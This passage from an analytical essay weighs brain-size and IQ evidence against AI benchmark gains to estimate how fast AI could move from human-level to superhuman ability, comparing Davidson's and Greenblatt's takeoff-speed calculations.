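| With the square of model size | 2 OOMs | 1 OOM |
| In proportion to model size | 1 OOM | 0.5 OOMs |

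Davidson first estimated about 1 order of magnitude from these figures, then raised the estimate to 2 or 3 because AI is much better at some tasks than others. For example, someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, but calculators have done it for decades.

The slope could also be steeper. Davidson used Pakkenberg and Gundersen's neuron counts to estimate that 10% more neurons might go with 5.8 extra IQ points, or 140 points for a tenfold increase. Davidson left this estimate out to be cautious and warned that the calculation might contain a mistake.

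### Estimates from chimpanzees and rats

Davidson also estimated the gap from other animals. A human brain does about three times as many operations per second as a chimpanzee's, and Davidson guesses that better "software" contributes another factor of three, for a total of roughly ten. If training data should grow in proportion to the brain, a brain that is effectively ten times bigger needs 100 times as much compute. If only the compute used during childhood counts, and the two species learn for about equally long, it needs ten times as much. So if a chimpanzee's brain falls just short of doing a fifth of cognitive tasks, the gap is 1 to 2 OOMs.

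Comparing humans with rats gives a much larger gap. Rat brains have about a hundredth as many synapses as ours, and Davidson again allows for differences in software, which brings the total difference to a factor of 1,000. If training data grow in proportion to brain size, that means 6 OOMs of training compute. Using lifetime compute instead gives 4.5 OOMs, because our childhood is about 30 times as long as a rat's. This gap is right only if rats could do a fifth of cognitive tasks had evolution selected them for it. Davidson considers that possible but finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible, and takes 3 OOMs as the best guess from animals.

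David Schneider-Joseph reviewed the work in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* and called the animal comparison "very ungrounded", because it depends on guessing what jobs a chimpanzee or rat could do in the right conditions. Basing the comparison on the rat instead of the chimpanzee multiplies the compute needed by at least several hundred.

### How Davidson weighed the evidence

Most of Davidson's other evidence comes from AI. Some tasks give feedback within seconds, while in others it takes months to find out whether a decision was good. If training needs a fixed number of rounds of feedback, a task with feedback after a month takes about five orders of magnitude more compute than one with feedback after ten seconds.

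Language tests vary in difficulty too. In one extrapolation, models needed 4 to 5 OOMs more compute to pass 90% on the last test than on the first. Davidson cut this to 3 OOMs because newer training recipes use compute better, then added 2 because real jobs vary more than language tests.

Progress within a single task can be faster. In the board game Go, 2,800 rating points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to the program AlphaGo, so covering that range would take four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. Language models seemed to need more compute, as Davidson judged that going from a fifth of language tasks to all of them would take about two more improvements the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

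Davidson gave each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Suggested gap in OOMs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AI that can do every task | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| What AI could already do | Limits how low the starting point can be | 3 |
| Time that tasks take to give feedback | More than 5 | 2 |
| Differences between tasks | About 5, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task | About 5 | 3 |
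| Brain size across species | About 3, perhaps 1 | 2 |
| Brain size among people | 2 to 3, perhaps 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The last row reflects how hard it can be to fit AI into existing ways of working. A company that can't easily use AI for half of a job may wait until AI can do nearly all of it, and many jobs might reach that point at about the same time.

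Davidson's overall guess was 4 OOMs, though neither 1 nor 8 would have surprised him. The forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives the same guess as a factor of 10,000. The five rows with a numerical estimate have a weighted average of 4.2 OOMs, or 5 without the two brain rows. Brain data therefore reduce the estimated gap by a factor of about six, which is modest compared with the factor of ten million between 1 and 8 OOMs.

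### From a gap to a number of years

Davidson converted the gap into time by dividing it by the annual growth rate of effective compute. In an earlier forecast, effective compute grew by 0.36 OOMs a year (a factor of 2.3) and later by 0.26. At those rates, AI would take 11 to 15 years to cross 4 OOMs.

Davidson's full model predicts a much faster takeoff because it includes both a surge of investment once people see what AI can do and a speedup in AI research from AI itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model predicts that AI will go from being able to do a fifth of tasks to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year.

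The low estimates from brains matter most because, if the gap is only 2 OOMs, developers might not have to wait for better chips or algorithms. Davidson describes a company that buys most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year and trains a model with 100 times as much compute as any earlier model. That company could cross the gap in a single training run. If the gap is 5 OOMs, it would still need 1,000 times more compute.

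### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research uses nearly the same data but measures ability in SDs. One SD of brain size, which Greenblatt takes to be 12% of volume, goes with about 0.3 SDs of IQ. Twenty increases of 12% make a brain about ten times as big, which corresponds to 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs of IQ. If compute is proportional to brain size, AI should therefore gain 6 SDs per OOM of compute, enough to go from three SDs below the human average to three above.

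If training data must grow in proportion to model size, a tenfold increase in compute makes the model only about three times bigger, and the slope falls to 3 SDs per OOM. The slope would also fall if bigger brains have more synapses per unit of volume, as the difference between chimpanzees and humans suggests. If synapse count rose with the square of volume, the slope would again be 3. For a relation halfway between proportional and square, Greenblatt gives 5, though the same method of compounding gives about 4.

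Greenblatt then compared these figures with the progress of AI models. GPT-4 used the equivalent of 10 to 30 times GPT-3.5's compute, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more. Both models have scores on exams for which the spread of human scores is known.

| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| SAT (reading and mathematics) | 0.5 SD |
| GRE quantitative | 1.0 SD |
| LSAT | 1.2 SD |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 SD |
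| AP calculus | 1.9 SD |

The average lead is 1.2 SDs, or 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. If the slope from brains applied, GPT-4 would have been ahead by 3 to 9 SDs. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 was close to full marks on some exams and the people who take AP calculus are not a random sample. But those problems are unlikely to hide a lead several times as large on all five exams.

OpenAI's reasoning models gave a similar result. On competitive programming and a school mathematics contest, o1 was about one SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about one SD better than o1. OpenAI said o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large.

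Greenblatt's central estimate is about 1.2 SDs per OOM, with huge error bars. Greenblatt assumes developers use part of each tenfold gain to run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed. If they used the whole gain to make each copy smarter, the estimate would be somewhat higher.

### Why Greenblatt trusts the AI figure more

The main reason is that Greenblatt wants to know what happens just after AI takes over AI research. At first, that research would probably continue the existing trend in machine learning, so that trend's slope is the one to extend.

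The slope estimated from brain data could also be too steep. Ageing and harmful mutations may shrink the brain and also impair it in other ways, which would make volume look more useful than it is. However, the studies of age groups and siblings suggest that a good part of the link between volume and intelligence remains.

Another problem is that a brain ten times bigger also does ten times as many operations every second of its life. An AI model trained with ten times the compute is usually only about three times bigger, so it does only about three times as many operations when someone uses it. Some of the benefit attributed to training in the brain calculation may therefore come from the extra operations the bigger brain does while thinking. Greenblatt would reduce 6 SDs to 4 or 5 for this reason.

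However, developers can enlarge a model and its training data together, while a person with a bigger brain gets no extra experience to learn from. Greenblatt therefore raises the estimate a little based on the brain data, and expects AI's slope to move closer to the brain's once AI is far beyond people. That expectation is a guess, and the exam results provide no support for it.

Games provide another test, but the results are ambiguous. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to slightly above that of the best. That is a gain of 1.9 SDs for less than three times the compute, or about 4 SDs per OOM. But comparing two moments in one run can exaggerate the slope, and other versions of the program seem to have improved more slowly. Davidson also notes that computers took decades to pass through the human range in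 chess, Go and draughts. A slope of 6 SDs per OOM is hard to reconcile with that history, unless compute and research effort in those games grew very slowly.

### Using a correlation of 0.2

Both calculations use a correlation of about 0.3 between brain volume and IQ. Most of the large studies found 0.19 to 0.28, and the best estimate within families is 0.18, so 0.2 is a more reasonable starting point for the *effect* of size.

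| Quantity | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: IQ points for a model ten times bigger | 110 | 72 |
| Davidson: gap for IQ 45 to 155, if data grow | 2 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
| Greenblatt: SDs per OOM, if data stay fixed | 6 | 4 |
| Greenblatt: SDs per OOM, if data grow | 3 | 2 |

The spread of brain sizes matters as much as the correlation. Greenblatt used an SD of 12%, but it was 9.5% in the UK Biobank sample that Cox and colleagues studied. With a narrower spread, the same gain in IQ comes from a smaller increase in volume, so the slope is steeper. With a correlation of 0.2 and an SD of 9.5%, the slope is 5 SDs per OOM if data stay fixed and 2.5 if data grow.

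Correcting the correlation brings the brain estimate closer to the AI estimate, but a gap of about a factor of two remains even with growing data. Davidson's range from IQ 45 to 155 spans 7.3 SDs. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, AI would need about 6 OOMs to cross it, instead of the 2 that Davidson estimated from brains.

### Applying the slope to smaller brains

Neither forecaster checked what the slope predicts for people with much less brain tissue than average, but the calculation is simple. Halving a brain is a change of 0.3 OOMs. At 6 SDs per tenfold change in size, it should cost 1.8 SDs, or 27 IQ points. A brain a third of the normal size, about as big as a chimpanzee's, should go with an IQ of 57. (The more exact ratio of 3.3 gives 53.)

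The table repeats this for shallower slopes. Greenblatt's figure for AI is about 1 SD per tenfold increase in compute. This corresponds to 1 SD per tenfold increase in *size* if compute is proportional to size, and to 2 SDs if compute grows with the square of size.

| SDs per tenfold change in size | IQ points lost by halving the brain | IQ with a brain a third of normal size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (correlation 0.3) | 27 | 57 |
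| 4 (correlation 0.2) | 18 | 71 |
| 2 (AI, if compute grows with the square of size) | 9 | 86 |
| 1 (AI, if compute is proportional to size) | 5 | 93 |

The hemispherectomy patients with the best-documented histories lost roughly 5 to 24 points. The steepest slope predicts a slightly larger loss, and the other three predict losses within that range. These results are therefore weak evidence against a correlation of 0.3, but they can't distinguish the brain slope from the AI slope. The test is also imperfect, because patients lose less than half of the brain and epilepsy itself does damage.

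Evidence from people with primary microcephaly, by contrast, suggests that brain size may matter more than these slopes imply. Even the steepest slope predicts an IQ of 73 for a halved brain, but many people with the condition score well below that, though their mutations may also do harm unrelated to brain size.

The two groups are compatible with a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3, but they don't rule out a much shallower relationship. They also can't show what happens above normal brain size. A brain may lose a lot of ability when it becomes too small for ordinary tasks, but gain little from growing larger than those tasks require.

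### Extrapolating beyond the human range

Davidson's range from IQ 45 to 155 includes all but about one person in 4,000. By Davidson's slope, if size alone accounted for that range, brains would vary from about a third of the average volume to about three times the average. Healthy human brains span about a quarter of that range on a logarithmic scale, so most of it consists of sizes at which nobody has measured how size affects IQ.

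Greenblatt forecasts that AI will gain 6 OOMs of effective compute in the first year after it fully automates AI research. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, that adds about 7 SDs. The system would already be close to the best human researchers, so the gain would put it about 11 SDs above the median researcher. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably reaches its limit at 7 to 9 SDs, so no human could serve as a comparison. With the slope from brains, the gain would be 18 to 36 SDs, and it is unclear what that would mean.

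An SD is also a poor guide to practical results at that level. In some fields, being far better than the best person may bring little extra benefit. AI research seems different within the human range, since the best researchers at a company achieve much more than the typical one. Greenblatt takes this as a reason to expect that the returns to greater ability won't vanish immediately above the top human, but accepts that they could shrink soon after.

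### Uneven abilities

People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others, but AI doesn't follow that pattern. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of essays with good spelling and punctuation, which AI could write in 2023 and many people can't. A single IQ score may therefore not predict which jobs an AI system can do.

Schneider-Joseph suggests plotting tasks on a chart. The horizontal axis is the lowest IQ at which a person can do the task, and the vertical axis is how hard the task is for a machine relative to a person. The brain-size calculation measures only the horizontal distance. AI also has to cover the vertical distance, so the true gap should be larger, possibly much larger.

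This makes the brain estimate a lower bound, and Schneider-Joseph objects to averaging lower bounds. Suppose one piece of evidence shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 5. The gap must then be at least 5, but averaging gives 3.5, which the second rules out. If Davidson's estimates from differences between tasks are sound, the brain data shouldn't lower them. This is a strong objection to the figure of 4 OOMs, although Davidson's point about partial automation could still justify a smaller number.

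The same reasoning weakens the comparison with chimpanzees. Primates have similar brains with similar strengths, so a primate species whose brains kept growing should overtake humans at nearly everything at about the same time. AI is likely to overtake people at one task after another, and to become useful well before it has overtaken them at everything.

Schneider-Joseph also disputes the assumption that data grow with brain size. The assumption has some support across species. Babies and young animals gradually learn to search for objects that they have seen someone hide, and species with more cortical neurons reach a given stage of this skill later. But a human has 65 times as many cortical neurons as a cat and takes only about 17 times as long (eight months rather than two weeks), so learning time rises more slowly than neuron count. Within a species, Schneider-Joseph knows of no evidence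 that bigger-brained individuals learn from more data. Davidson's 2 OOMs from human brains should therefore be 1.

None of this convinced Schneider-Joseph that takeoff would be slow. A new algorithm or way of prompting models could close the remaining gap without the compute that Davidson's model requires. Having language models write out their reasoning was an early example of a gain that measures of training efficiency don't capture well.

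### Evidence from 2026

By late 2026, researchers could observe how AI speeds up AI research instead of inferring it from brains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

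These figures show how uneven AI's ability is even within one profession. The rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is about 1.0 units on the formula used earlier for animal tests, which relates success to ability and difficulty. The difference between 25% and 79% is 2.4 units. At that pace, AI would need about 16 months to become as good at the harder work as it already is at the easier work. The estimate is rough because researchers may hand over different tasks as agents improve. Still, it supports Schneider-Joseph's view that differences between tasks account for much of the gap.

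Takeoff speed also depends on the order of automation, a question Schneider-Joseph raised. If AI learns to do AI research before most other work, it can speed up its own progress through the rest of the gap, and takeoff will be shorter than a model based on the average task predicts. There was reason to expect AI research to be automated early, because it involves a lot of programming, which computers can often check automatically. OpenAI's agents were already doing nearly half of the medium-length tasks unaided, though the harder coding could hold back the rest.

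We can't infer the slope from any of these figures. Agents improve faster if each tenfold increase in effective compute brings more ability, or if effective compute grows faster, and we can't tell from success rates alone which is the cause. A success rate that doubles in seven months is therefore compatible with both the brain slope and the AI slope.

### How the slope affects takeoff

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models what happens once AI does all of the research at an AI company. It assumes that AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. The amount of hardware stays fixed, so all further progress comes from better software.

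Their median guess is that software progress would immediately become eight times faster than it was in 2020–2024. Whether it then speeds up or slows down depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If that number is more than one, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. Their median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

The model also uses brain data to estimate how much room for improvement is left. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person learns everything up to adulthood with about 10²⁴ operations. If training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ operations, it is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. They expect further gains beyond the human level, because human brains get too little data for their size and people spend much of their time on things unrelated to their jobs. They allow for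 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement before software reaches its limits, and call this a massive uncertainty.

They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is about a 1,000-fold increase.

The table shows how long AI would take to cross six SDs, from three below the human average to three above, at each slope and speed. The slowest speed comes from Davidson's 2023 calculation without feedback, the middle one is the recent pace, and the fastest is three years of progress in a single year.

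| SDs per OOM of compute | Compute grows 2.3× a year | Compute grows 10× a year | Compute grows 1,000× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (AI models) | 14 years | 5 years | 20 months |
| 2 (brains, correlation 0.2, data grow) | 8 years | 3 years | 12 months |
| 3 (brains, correlation 0.3, data grow) | 6 years | 2 years | 8 months |
| 6 (brains, correlation 0.3, data fixed) | 3 years | 1 year | 4 months |

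The fastest column applies only after AI has automated AI research, so AI would already have reached the top of the human range in that field. In that column, six SDs is more useful as a measure of distance *beyond* the best researchers. AI would cover that distance in under two years even with the shallowest slope.

The time to cross the effective FLOP gap also depends on how fast effective FLOP grows. At the recent pace, AI would cross a gap of 1 OOM in one year, 4 OOMs in four years and 8 OOMs in eight. If effective FLOP grew 1,000-fold a year, even 8 OOMs would take less than three years.

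Using the steepest brain slope instead of the AI slope makes the crossing five times faster, while using the fastest growth of compute instead of the slowest makes it more than eight times faster. A forecaster who knew the exact slope would therefore still be uncertain about takeoff speed, mainly because they wouldn't know how much AI will accelerate its own development.
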